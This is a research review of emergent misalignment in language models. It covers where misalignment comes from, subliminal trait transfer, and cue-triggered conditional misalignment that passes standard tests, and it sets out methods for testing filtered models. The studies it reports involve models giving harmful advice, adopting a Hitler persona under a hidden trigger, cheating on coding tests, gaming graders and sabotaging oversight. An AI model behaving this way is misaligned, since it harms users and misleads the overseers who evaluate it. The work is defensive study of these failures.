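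Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often, and GPT-5.5 did so in early tests of the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* traces the habit partly to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, which gave unusually high rewards to metaphors about creatures. Goblin mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. An investigator who searched only the coding data would have missed the personality training.

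### Tendencies from pre-training

If fine-tuning strengthens a harmful persona that the model already has, as the leading explanation holds, then bad advice is the trigger and the origin lies further back. Vetter and colleagues went looking for it. They fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and made a second version of each with sound answers on the same subject. On 44 test prompts, they then calculated for every sparse-autoencoder feature

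shift = (average activity in the misaligned version) − (average activity in the sound version)

Changes common to all medical training cancel out. The researchers picked about 30 features per model from those that rose most, choosing ones whose descriptions suggested jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation or similar behavior. They amplified these one at a time in aligned models, and a fifth of them caused misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced the 62% rate mentioned earlier, compared with only 35% from fine-tuning that model on harmful answers. Features picked at random from those with the largest shifts almost never caused misalignment.

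Steering shows that the tendency existed before the harmful fine-tuning, but not which earlier training produced it. To look for its origin, Vetter and colleagues scored one million web documents by how strongly they activated 23 of these features. The top documents included fan pages about villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and sarcastic opinion posts. These documents show the kind of text that may have shaped the features, but the models' pre-training data is secret, so nobody knows whether it included them.

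The researchers then fine-tuned models on the documents. For each of three features, they selected 1,000 documents, had a language model write a matching user request for each, and cleaned up the text without changing its content or tone. In a second version, a model used each document only as inspiration for a new question and answer. These are the results at the highest learning rate:

| Training data | Gemma 2 9B, misaligned | Gemma 3 27B, misaligned |
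|---|---|---|
| Cleaned-up web documents | 2.3% (73% incoherent) | 4.6% (32% incoherent) |
| Synthetic pairs inspired by the same documents | 6.3% (16% incoherent) | 10.4% (10% incoherent) |
| Synthetic pairs inspired by random documents | 3.8% | 4.0% |

The human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment. The high-learning-rate results are hard to interpret because an incoherent answer can't count as misaligned. However, gentler training on 500 documents kept both Gemma models mostly coherent and produced misalignment rates below 1%. The synthetic pairs were more effective at causing misalignment, even when the documents came from the other model's feature. The last row shows that the choice of documents also mattered. It is unclear whether the synthetic pairs were more effective because of their question-and-answer form or because a model had phrased them. Testing human-written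 questions and answers with the same content would help distinguish between these explanations.

Testing directly whether misbehavior originates in pre-training requires changing the pre-training data, which is too expensive for a large model. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did this with a model the size of GPT-2 small and an artificial language. Each task had two valid answer rules, one of which the researchers arbitrarily labeled misaligned. They pre-trained models on different mixtures of the two, aligned them all, and then trained each one briefly on misaligned answers to a single task in a single domain. For the hardest task, raising the misaligned share of pre-training from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled how far the misalignment spread, from 7% to 15%. For the easiest task, it made little difference. Pre-training can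 therefore affect how a model responds to later fine-tuning, even after alignment, though "misaligned" had no moral content in this experiment.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers limited evidence from real models. It compared the probabilities that three versions of a model assigned to one harmful answer, a wish to kill dangerous humans. The probability was very low for the version trained as an assistant, but much higher for the original base model and the misaligned model, which had similar probabilities. This suggests that fine-tuning had removed a restraint rather than taught something new. But the comparison covers only one answer, and Wang and colleagues had found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training also became misaligned.

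An investigator would suspect that the behavior originated in pre-training if very different bad examples brought it out, or if steering the starting model produced it without fine-tuning. Filtering the fine-tuning data can still work if it removes every trigger, as it did with Rosser and Lee's finance mixture, but the next flawed dataset may bring the behavior back. Filtering the pre-training data would deal with the origin, although Vetter and colleagues lacked the resources to test this. They did suppress the behavior in Llama by amplifying a feature for the assistant's role, which cut the misalignment rate after training on bad medical data from 22.9% to 1.7%. Wang and colleagues suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by training on a few correct answers, even when these came from another domain.

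### The form of the examples

Vetter and colleagues' synthetic pairs suggest that content alone doesn't determine an example's effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* tested this by rewriting datasets in a different format. Bad medical advice became code that returned the same advice, and insecure code became an answer to someone asking for help. The misalignment rate fell in every case, by 52.5% on average, even though a reader who rates content would flag the same examples in both versions.

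Askin and colleagues separated the subject of a request from its task. They built harmful datasets for every combination of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarization), and trained a model on each. Misalignment spread more easily to a new subject than to a new task, so a model trained on bad medical tutoring was more likely to misbehave as a finance tutor than as a summarizer of medical texts. The pattern was sharper in the artificial language, where training on one task raised the misaligned share of answers to that task by 37 percentage points on average across subjects. The share rose by similar amounts for two tasks with a related structure, but by at most five points for tasks with a different structure.

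In the artificial language, misalignment also spread further from tasks that the model had learned well. The researchers suggest that a model may handle an easy task the same way for every subject, so changing how it handles the task for one subject changes it for all. Two examples with equally bad content could therefore have different effects if one involves an easier task for the model. An investigator can check whether form is part of the cause by rewriting the flagged examples in another format, with the same content, and training again.

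### Traits in clean-looking text

Sometimes the training data contains no bad content to flag. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with some trait writes text unrelated to that trait, and a "student" model trained on the text acquires the trait. In the main experiments of *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), the teachers had traits such as a preference for owls or broad misalignment, and they wrote only sequences of numbers.

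The effect occurs only when the teacher and the student share the same base model, as Cloud and colleagues reported in an earlier summary of the work. They also proved a theorem, which Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, describe: a single, sufficiently small training step on any of the teacher's output moves the student towards the teacher. A simplified case shows why. Suppose both models start from the same weights and the teacher has since moved by a small amount Δ. On any input, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is a table of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

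step = η Jᵀ J Δ

and the overlap between this step and the teacher's own movement is

Δ · step = η |JΔ|²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whether the input is about owls or arithmetic. If the student starts from different weights, the two models don't share J, and the guarantee no longer holds. Even with shared weights, the movement may be too small for the trait to show.

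In practice the effect is inconsistent. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that it depended on the rank of the adapter in Qwen2.5-7B, vanished with full fine-tuning, and didn't occur in Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it consistently in GPT-4.1 models, but they trained these through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the training method. The effect can also pass through ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), training on faithful paraphrases of unrelated text raised a preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and the preference rose by 18.1 points even when the text contradicted it.

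Askin and colleagues tested whether visible bad answers carry misalignment from teacher to student. They misaligned a teacher on one subject and task, then had an aligned student from the same model answer 240 ordinary prompts. For each token the student chose, training compared two probabilities:

loss = sum over tokens of [log p(token) for the student − log p(token) for the teacher]

The student thus learns to favor text that the teacher assigns high probability to, without training on any text the teacher generated. In one version, a judge removed any student answer that scored 60 or less out of 100 for alignment or coherence before the student trained on it, which discarded 15% to 20% of the answers.

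| Student | Misalignment rate, unfiltered | Misalignment rate, filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 36.8% | 37.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 34.4% | 33.8% |

Filtering made no difference, so the student wasn't just reinforcing its own occasional bad answers. But a misaligned teacher still scored every token that remained, which doesn't happen when an ordinary dataset is filtered. When students instead trained in the usual way on the teachers' own answers, filtered by the same rule, the average rates were lower but still 26% to 30%. Some of those answers may have been mildly bad, since a score of 61 was enough to pass. That is less likely with math problems, yet a Llama student trained on filtered math solutions from misaligned teachers gave misaligned answers to medical and sports questions 25.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model.

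In the reverse experiment, Askin and colleagues trained a misaligned Llama student to match an aligned teacher's probabilities on 800 of the harmful examples that had misaligned it. The student's misalignment rate fell from 75.3% to 3.3%. The harmful text served only as context, and the teacher's probabilities determined what the student learned.

Gradient-based attribution might find subliminal examples that a reader can't, because it doesn't depend on understanding the text. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on number sequences that transmitted a liking for particular animals. For a Qwen model and dogs, training on the 30% of sequences with the highest EK-FAC scores produced the full effect, and removing the highest-scoring sequences reduced it sharply. The method worked less well for elephants, and in OLMo 3 the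 scores for whole sequences were close to useless except for dogs. Scores for single tokens were more reliable. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), five tokens per sequence accounted for about 70% of the difference between the predictions of biased and neutral versions of a model, so averaging over a whole example could easily hide the signal.

In tests by Weckbecker and colleagues, the best method masked "divergence tokens", the places where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. But it requires those other teachers, which an investigator who doesn't know the trait can't easily build.

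When the cause is subliminal, a developer would see misbehavior but find nothing suspicious in the data. The developer can check for this by training a model from a different family on the same examples. Openly bad advice should misalign that model too, while a subliminal trait should mostly fail to transfer. The simplest remedy is to record which model wrote each example, test those models for bad behavior, and replace the text from any that fail.

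Egan and colleagues propose a way to remove a trait without knowing what it is. They have one teacher write datasets for several unrelated tasks, fine-tune the same base model on each, and compare the changes in the weights. Suppose three datasets move the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 along a trait direction, and by 2, 6 and 10 along a direction for some useful skill. The average change is mostly skill (6 against 1), but dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and about 0.6 for the skill, because the trait barely varies between datasets. Developers can amplify the resulting direction to see what it does, then subtract it. The method recovered animal preferences in a Qwen model and suppressed them with almost no loss of ability on the tasks. The experiments didn't cover misalignment, and the method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait to find.

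### Behavior attached to shared tokens

Every example in a chat dataset has the same markers that open and close each turn, the same header before the assistant's reply, and often the same default system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation. Fine-tuning could attach a behavior to these tokens instead of to the subject of the examples. Ordinary prompts contain the same tokens, so the behavior would then appear on any topic. This is the idea behind the "piggyback hypothesis" from a 2026 paper by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues. Masud and Parvez list the paper among studies that locate emergent misalignment in the model's representations of its input.

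Nief and colleagues found the clearest example of a behavior attaching to part of the prompt in subliminal learning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, with Qwen's default system prompt in every example. With the best adapter, the model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the same system prompt, but in only 12.9% under an empty one. They then switched adapters on and off at individual tokens. For cats and eagles, an adapter active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt kept most of the effect, while one active everywhere else had almost none. When they trained with an empty system prompt, the effect moved to the chat template's markers, and training without a template removed it.

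*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied four other behaviors, including mentioning goblins and cheating on coding tests. The researchers trained 120 models, each with one of 15 system prompts, and measured whether the behavior spread to other prompts. It spread further when the training prompt put the model in a state close to its default persona. For goblins and cheating, they also replaced the trained model's activations at selected tokens with those from before training. Behaviors that spread widely depended more on the assistant's header, which all prompts share, while narrow ones depended more on the system prompt.

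None of these experiments used bad advice. Shared tokens also can't fully explain emergent misalignment, because misbehavior that depended on them alone should appear equally on every prompt. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* found instead that misbehavior was strongest on prompts whose activations lay close to the training data, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and how evil the answers were.

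An investigator can test for this cause by changing the system prompt or the template while keeping the question the same. A large change in the misalignment rate would suggest that the scaffolding is responsible. Ranking examples helps little here, because every example contains the same tokens. The remaining remedy is to change the training. Zhao and colleagues add a penalty when the model's answers under the default prompt drift from the original model's, much like the penalty Soligo, Turner and colleagues used to confine a model's bad advice to medicine. In Llama, Zhao's penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5% to 6.1%. Mentions rose slightly, from 60.1% to 64.0%, under the training prompt, "You are a helpful assistant", which many real applications use.

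## Misalignment that passes standard tests but returns with certain prompts

A behavior tied to one part of the prompt is easy to miss, because a test that leaves that part out won't trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues found that emergent misalignment can also depend on part of the prompt, which they call conditional misalignment. Some of their models gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions but gave many when the same questions came with a cue from the flawed training data, such as an instruction to write the answer as a Python string. That instruction can bring out harmful advice or extreme views that have nothing to do with code.

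Their April 2026 paper tested three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing the flawed data with good data, training on good data afterwards, and rewording the training prompts so that the flawed replies seem acceptable. It did not test filtering, but the results are relevant there too, because a filter that misses some bad examples leaves a dataset much like one of the paper's mixtures.

### Diluting the flawed data

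For the first mixture, the researchers generated 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes and 3,000 for other dishes. Every fish recipe contains something dangerous, such as crushed oleander leaves on baked cod, with no warning. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on datasets in which 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes were for poisonous fish dishes and the rest were for safe dishes without fish. Then they asked the eight standard questions, each in its usual form and in a version about fish or the sea. They didn't count answers that were recipes.

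These are three of the results for GPT-4o with 20% poisonous recipes:

| Question | Usual form | Sea-related form |
|---|---|---|
| How to make a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Feeling bored (on a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Historical guests for a dinner party (with seafood) | 0% | 1.4% |

Owain Evans, who supervised the project, gave an example of the difference on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Qureshi, 2026). The model suggested freelancing when asked how to make money quickly, but when the same question was about the maritime industry, it suggested something like stealing cargo from ships.

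Each model gave 100 answers per question, so a rate of 8.7% represents fewer than nine answers, and the individual figures are rough. But both models gave more misaligned answers to sea-related questions than to ordinary ones at every dilution. A general test of truthfulness didn't reveal the problem either, since this GPT-4o model scored as well as the original. The difference between sea-related and ordinary questions was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even when only 10% of the recipes were poisonous.

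Fish predicted poison perfectly in this data, which made the rule easy to learn. The second mixture combined the original insecure code with ordinary chat, which paired requests from an Anthropic dataset with helpful replies from GPT-4.1. The researchers tested the models with no system prompt and with one that told them to fill in a template and format the answer as a Python string.

| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, no cue | GPT-4o, Python cue | GPT-4.1, no cue | GPT-4.1, Python cue |
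|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

When ordinary chat made up a tenth of the training data, the models showed almost no misalignment on the standard test, but more than a fifth of their answers were misaligned when the prompt included the cue. When insecure code made up only 10% of the data, the standard test found no misalignment. The cue still brought out misaligned answers when insecure code made up 5%. Dubiński and colleagues note that a similar amount of insecure code without the chat data had produced a detectable effect on standard tests, so the chat data was hiding misalignment.

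Less exact cues also brought the misalignment back. Embedding the question in web application code raised the rate, and noting that the user was a professional Python programmer raised it by a smaller amount. For a DeepSeek model trained on a mixture of chat and bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner, which many real users might make.

With the Python cue, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but the rates for some individual questions didn't. When the question offered GPT-4o one wish, misaligned answers became less common over part of the range as that share grew. The researchers trained six models at each of three dilutions to check that this wasn't noise. Removing some of the insecure examples could therefore make a model's answers to a particular question worse.

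### Why the cue still works

Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning lowers the loss in two ways, by making the model worse in general and by making it worse in contexts that resemble the flawed data. A toy calculation shows why good data might remove only the general part. Let g be the strength of a harmful tendency that applies to every prompt, and c the strength of an extra one that applies only to prompts about code. A fraction p of the training examples are insecure code, which the model fits best when g + c = 1. The rest are harmless chat, which it fits best when g = 0. The loss is then

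loss = p(1 − g − c)² + (1 − p)g²

If the data is all insecure code, any combination with g + c = 1 fits perfectly. Training that starts with g and c at zero raises them at the same rate, so both end at 0.5. If the data includes any chat, the only perfect fit is g = 0 and c = 1, and long enough training will reach it.

| Training data | Harmful tendency on ordinary prompts (g) | Harmful tendency on code prompts (g + c) |
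|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 0.5 | 1 |
| Insecure code and chat | 0 | 1 |
| Chat only | 0 | 0 |

Real models follow this pattern loosely. GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on ordinary prompts and 65% of the time on prompts that evoked coding. When chat was added to the mixture, the rate fell almost to zero on ordinary prompts and to 22–25% on coding prompts for the mixtures in the table. Dilution seems to have weakened the conditional part too, which the toy calculation doesn't predict, although the two experiments may have used different coding prompts.

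### Training on good data afterwards

A developer who discovers that a model is misaligned may prefer to train it further instead of starting again. Dubiński and colleagues tested this approach by fine-tuning models on insecure code alone and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of the same chat data. After 10,000 examples, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the Python cue, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without the cue.

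That ratio is based on very few answers. Three models with 800 answers each give at most 2,400, so 0.41% is about ten misaligned answers with the cue, compared with about one without it. If the answers are independent, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true ratio could be far from ten. The effect itself is more credible because misalignment under the cue also survived in GPT-4.1, in a DeepSeek model that received about 43,000 chat examples, and after training on a different set of good data.

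Later training nevertheless removed much more of the conditional misalignment than dilution did. The insecure dataset has 6,000 examples, which made up 37.5% of the repaired GPT-4o's fine-tuning data. A model trained on a mixture with only 20% insecure code still had a misalignment rate of 22.3% with the cue. The order of the data evidently matters, unless differences in the training settings explain the gap. In the toy calculation, later chat training lowers g from 0.5 to 0 but leaves c at 0.5, because the chat examples contain no code. Real chat training must have removed most of c too.

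Whether 0.41% is acceptable depends on how many people use the model. Evans told Qureshi that even a one-in-1,000 chance of seriously misaligned behavior would affect many people if a billion used the model every month.

Good data may also repair less when it differs more from the tasks on which the model misbehaves. Dubiński and colleagues describe an Anthropic experiment (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning and became broadly misaligned. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests in which the model carried out tasks as an agent.

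### Rewording the training prompts

Training on the educational version of the insecure-code data had seemed harmless in the original tests. Dubiński and colleagues put each standard question inside a classroom request like the ones in that data, except that the request said the answer would *not* intentionally contain errors. GPT-4.1 models trained on the educational data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with the classroom request and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code almost never gave misaligned answers in either case.

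This partly supports the Nature referee who saw the educational wording as a strong contextual cue. In GPT-4.1, the wording seems to have confined the misbehavior to similar prompts instead of preventing it. But in GPT-4o, the misbehavior rate with the classroom request was only 0.3%, so there was little hidden misbehavior to explain.

Inoculation prompting deliberately uses a similar idea. The developer adds an instruction to the training examples that asks for the unwanted trait, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and leaves it out when people use the model. Because the instruction already makes the bad replies likely, learning them requires less change to how the model behaves without it. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues found this method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic began using it to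 train Claude.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned eight GPT-4.1 models on insecure code with the "malicious, evil" instruction. The models passed the standard test without a system prompt but gave misaligned answers with several system prompts, at rates of up to 31%. Some of these prompts, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", were harmless and did not cause misalignment in the original GPT-4.1 or in models trained on secure code.

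Another experiment used a dataset with nothing visibly harmful in it. The dataset combined 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 questions about personal matters, such as a favorite composer, whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction. Models trained on this data behaved normally without that instruction, but when a prompt included it, they called themselves Hitler in 31% of answers to a question about their name.

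Adding the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly stopped models from claiming to be Hitler in most runs, as long as the test had no system prompt. When the test included the inoculation prompt, the rate was close to 100%. Some models also claimed to be Hitler when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. Rates varied a lot between seeds, from 0% to 90% for one similar prompt. A different inoculation prompt, about well-known people of the 20th century, was safer in this respect because only close paraphrases brought the persona back.

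All these tests used the formatting instruction, so the inoculated models needed two cues at once, which makes the persona harder to find. The effect on general misalignment was milder. The share of misaligned answers was 11% without inoculation, 6% with it, and 13% when the test also included the inoculation prompt.

### Training on the model's own words

In Anthropic's reinforcement learning, unlike in these experiments, the model learns from text it wrote itself, including its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested whether either difference makes inoculation safer. They asked models for confident wrong answers to trivia questions, then fine-tuned each model on its own answers or on another model's, with an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. The table gives misalignment rates when the test included the inoculation prompt.

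| Model | Trained on another model's answers | Trained on its own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21.6% | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.1% | 15.1% |

Training models on their own answers reduced misalignment a great deal in DeepSeek, somewhat in GPT-4.1 and hardly at all in Qwen. With the educational code, however, GPT-4.1's rate of misalignment under the classroom request was 8.0% after training on code written by Claude and 0% after training on code it had written itself.

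The important difference may be how low a probability the model assigns to the training text. The researchers collected wrong answers from five models, ranked them by the probability that the model being trained assigned to them, and fine-tuned on each level separately. For DeepSeek, the misalignment rate under the inoculation prompt rose from 0.2% with the most probable answers to 8.7% with the second least probable. Qwen's rose from 2.7% to 15.8%. Without inoculation during training, DeepSeek's rate showed no such rise and Qwen's was fairly flat.

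Training on reasoning may explain only a small part of the fall in DeepSeek's rate. The rate was 18.4% when the answers in the training data had at most eight words. It fell to 3.1% when the data came from a Qwen model that reasoned before answering and included its reasoning. But the rate was 6.3% when the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only the answers. Those answers had at least 20 words, so length or format could explain much of the fall. Only the drop from 6.3% to 3.1% measures the effect of the reasoning text. In Qwen, training on reasoning brought no improvement, with a rate of 17.0%.

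### When the prompt alone confines the behavior

These experiments might suggest that a model needs harmless examples to learn when not to misbehave. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* tested this by fine-tuning Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on harmful examples, each with a trigger in the prompt.

Ordinary training on harmful data gave these models misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5%. After training with triggers, the rates were 12.2% to 22.8% when the test included the trigger and 0.0% to 1.0% when it didn't. Rephrased triggers also produced misalignment, so the models had learned something about the triggers' meaning, not just their exact wording.

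In its simplest form, the toy calculation gets this wrong, because it predicts that training on bad examples alone leaves half of the tendency visible on every prompt. It fits better if the trigger is a stronger feature than what all prompts share. If the trigger's signal is s times as strong, training from zero leaves a general tendency of 1/(1 + s²). For s = 3, the general tendency is only 0.1, while the tendency with the trigger still reaches 1.

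Even an irrelevant prompt can sometimes confine what a model learns to contexts where that prompt appears. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and nielsrolf (2026) trained models on insecure code with various fixed system prompts. A prompt unrelated to misbehavior substantially reduced emergent misalignment when they tested the model without it. Training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" also lowered the rate. They trained only one seed per condition, but the pattern held in several of their seven setups, though not all.

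Some of inoculation's apparent benefit may therefore come from the mismatch between the training and test prompts. Riché and nielsrolf tested this by using thousands of rephrased inoculation prompts instead of one fixed prompt. With the rephrased prompts, inoculation no longer reduced misalignment in the insecure-code experiment. In another experiment, a fixed prompt meant to suppress a playful style also suppressed the French the model was supposed to learn. Rephrasing the prompt recovered most of the French.

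The same mismatch can distort a filtering experiment. If a team trains the unfiltered model with one system prompt and the filtered model with another, then tests both with the first, the filtered model may seem better aligned only because its test prompt differs from its training prompt.

### What this means for filtering

Filtering can leave a developer in one of three situations, and the evidence from Dubiński and colleagues applies to each differently.

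If a developer deletes every flawed example and retrains from the model as it was before fine-tuning, no cue can bring back what the model would have learned from those examples, because it never saw them. The new weights depend only on the starting model, the remaining data and the training procedure, including its random choices. This conclusion follows from the procedure rather than from an experiment, though the secure-code models' near-zero rates of misalignment under the classroom request are consistent with it.

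The guarantee covers only the deleted examples. The starting model may already have the tendency, and the remaining data may carry it without visible signs, as in subliminal learning. Flawed examples can also be hard to identify. Evans pointed out to Qureshi that a filter judging the 90 answers about Hitler one at a time might pass them all, because each is harmless on its own and only the combination identifies him.

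If the filter misses some flawed examples, the developer retrains on a mixture of good and bad data. Dubiński and colleagues showed that such mixtures can hide misalignment, even with only 5% insecure code. This suggests, but doesn't show, that the examples a filter misses would do the same. For example, if a dataset has 9,000 pieces of insecure code and 1,000 ordinary chats, deleting 8,750 pieces of the code (97%) leaves a mixture with 20% insecure code. If GPT-4o then behaved as it did in the 20% experiment, its misalignment rate with the Python cue would fall only from 25.0% to 22.3%. The standard test would detect almost no misalignment before or after the filtering.

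A real filter could do better than this. It would leave a much smaller dataset, and 250 examples may be too few to cause misalignment, since models trained on 500 unique pieces of insecure code showed little of it in the original experiment. An influence-based filter would also tend to leave the weaker examples, while Dubiński and colleagues did not select theirs by influence. But the 90 Hitler answers were enough to create a hidden persona when the model trained on them seven times. They made up 2.9% of their dataset, about the same share as the bad advice that the judge missed in the finance test.

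Dilution can also hide the problem from the attribution method. In the 90% mixture, the insecure code adds less than half a percentage point to GPT-4o's misalignment rate on the standard questions. With the Python cue, it adds close to 25 points, assuming a model trained only on the chat data has a rate near zero. A query built from answers to the standard questions would therefore contain almost no misaligned answers to trace. Adding cues to those questions before collecting the answers would produce more of them.

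If the developer keeps the misaligned model and trains it on good data, what the model first learned stays in the weights unless the new training overwrites it. The experiments with later chat training show that some of it can survive and reappear when a prompt contains a cue, but they don't show that repair is always worse than filtering. GPT-4o's rate after repair was 0.41%, far below the diluted model's 22.3%, so a developer who can find only some of the bad examples might do best to remove those, retrain, and finish with good data. Dubiński and colleagues did not test that combination.

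They think the remedies they did test are still worth using, provided developers know that a clean result on standard questions doesn't rule out conditional misalignment. The remedies often eliminate misalignment on ordinary prompts and make it less frequent when a cue is present, although the Hitler experiment shows that inoculation can create a powerful new cue. A partial filter would probably help similarly, but it would give the least protection to people whose requests resemble the flawed data, who are the main users of a model fine-tuned to write code.

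## Checking whether a filtered model is clean

A developer who has filtered a dataset and retrained the model should therefore test it on requests that resemble the flawed data, as well as the standard questions. No experiment described so far included such a test after filtering insecure code or bad advice by attribution, though others may have. Goodfire's researchers came closest, because the harmful behavior they reduced depended on a formatting instruction in the prompt. But they knew about that instruction in advance and built their scores from prompts that contained it, whereas somebody looking for leftover misalignment usually has to guess what triggers it. The four steps below draw on separate studies, and the combination is untested.

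### Step 1: Test with cues from the flagged examples

Any flawed examples that the filter missed probably resemble the ones it caught, so the flagged examples are the best source of cues for test questions. The developer can copy their format, as Dubiński and colleagues did by asking for answers as Python strings, or their subject, as they did by changing a question about a road trip to one about a fishing trip. Phrases that recur in the flagged requests are also worth copying, as is the system prompt from training, including any default that the chat template added unnoticed. The developer should also ask each question without the cue to measure how much difference the cue makes.

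Some test cues should sound harmless or even reassuring. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) cites a model that was inoculated with "You are a malicious, evil assistant" and became misaligned again under the system prompt "You write secure code".

Three models should answer every prompt: the filtered model, the unfiltered model and a control trained only on good data. The filtered model's results can then be read as follows:

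| Without the cue | With the cue | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | No sign of leftover misalignment for this cue |
| Low | Above the control | Conditional misalignment, probably from flawed examples that the filter missed |
| Same as the control | High, but the same as the control | The cue, the starting model or the good data is responsible |
| Above the control | Above the control | Enough flawed data remains to cause ordinary emergent misalignment |

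Testing the cue on the unfiltered model shows whether the cue elicits misaligned answers. If it doesn't, a clean result for the filtered model is little evidence that the filtering worked.

A filtered model could respond to a cue more strongly than the unfiltered one. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 970 examples in which the assistant games a grading rule, all with a system prompt saying that its only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt in the test, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, not far above the untrained model's 4.3%. They then replaced about 80% of the examples with the model's own ordinary answers to similar tasks, given under a normal system prompt. The misalignment rate rose to 15.7% with the grading prompt but stayed at 4.5% with the normal one.

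Their explanation is that the system prompt and the task always occur together in the flawed data, so training can attach the bad behavior to the task. The good examples contain the same kind of task without the behavior, which makes the system prompt the better predictor of it. A filter that removes most but not all of the flawed examples can create this kind of mixture. The developer should test a model trained on the whole filtered dataset, because training on the suspicious leftovers alone might not reveal the problem.

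The size of the effect depends on the good data. The rate was 9.7% when the good examples were general instructions and 6.0% when they were math problems. These figures are somewhat inflated because Clarke and colleagues report each run at its worst point.

### Step 2: Sample enough answers

Suppose that a model gives n independent answers and none is misaligned. The upper 95% bound on its true misalignment rate p is the value at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

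(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 800 answers, the bound is 0.37%. The GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues repaired with good data gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time with the Python cue. At that rate, a sample of 800 answers would contain no misaligned ones about 4% of the time. Without the cue, the rate was about a tenth as high, and a sample of 800 would contain none 72% of the time.

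| True misalignment rate | Answers needed for a 95% chance of at least one misaligned answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.41% | 730 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

A larger test lowers the bound. If a model gave a thousand answers to each of the 56 questions in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* and none were misaligned, the bound would be about 0.005%. Comparing two models takes more answers than detecting a single misaligned answer. If the control's rate is 0.5% and the filtered model's is 1%, each model must give about 4,700 answers for an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference.

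These calculations assume independent answers, but answers to the same question tend to be alike. In the repaired GPT-4o, misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. If one question in ten brings out misbehavior, a random set of eight has a 43% chance of including no such question, no matter how many times the model answers each one. With 56 questions, the chance falls to 0.3%. Once each question has a few dozen answers, adding new questions is therefore more useful than sampling the old ones again.

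A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how similar answers to the same question are. With 100 answers to each of eight questions and an invented ρ of 0.05, the 800 answers count as about 134 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.37% to 2.2%.

Training runs vary as well, so the answers should come from several retrained models. Someone should read every answer the judge flags, since at these rates a few of its mistakes can change the result. After Wang and colleagues repaired a misaligned GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on secure code, its remaining misalignment rate of 0.1% came from a single ambiguous answer.

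### Step 3: Look for traces in the activations

A model's activations can change before its answers do. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples, varying the share of bad ones, and measured the activity of the "toxic persona" feature. The activity rose substantially when only 5% of the code or health advice was bad, although the misalignment score was still 0%.

The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed that it had become more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. The feature pointed to a real problem that the main test missed. For the 5% mixtures, Wang and colleagues don't report whether any cue would have brought out misaligned answers, so the feature's increased activity there is a reason to test further rather than proof of hidden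 misbehavior.

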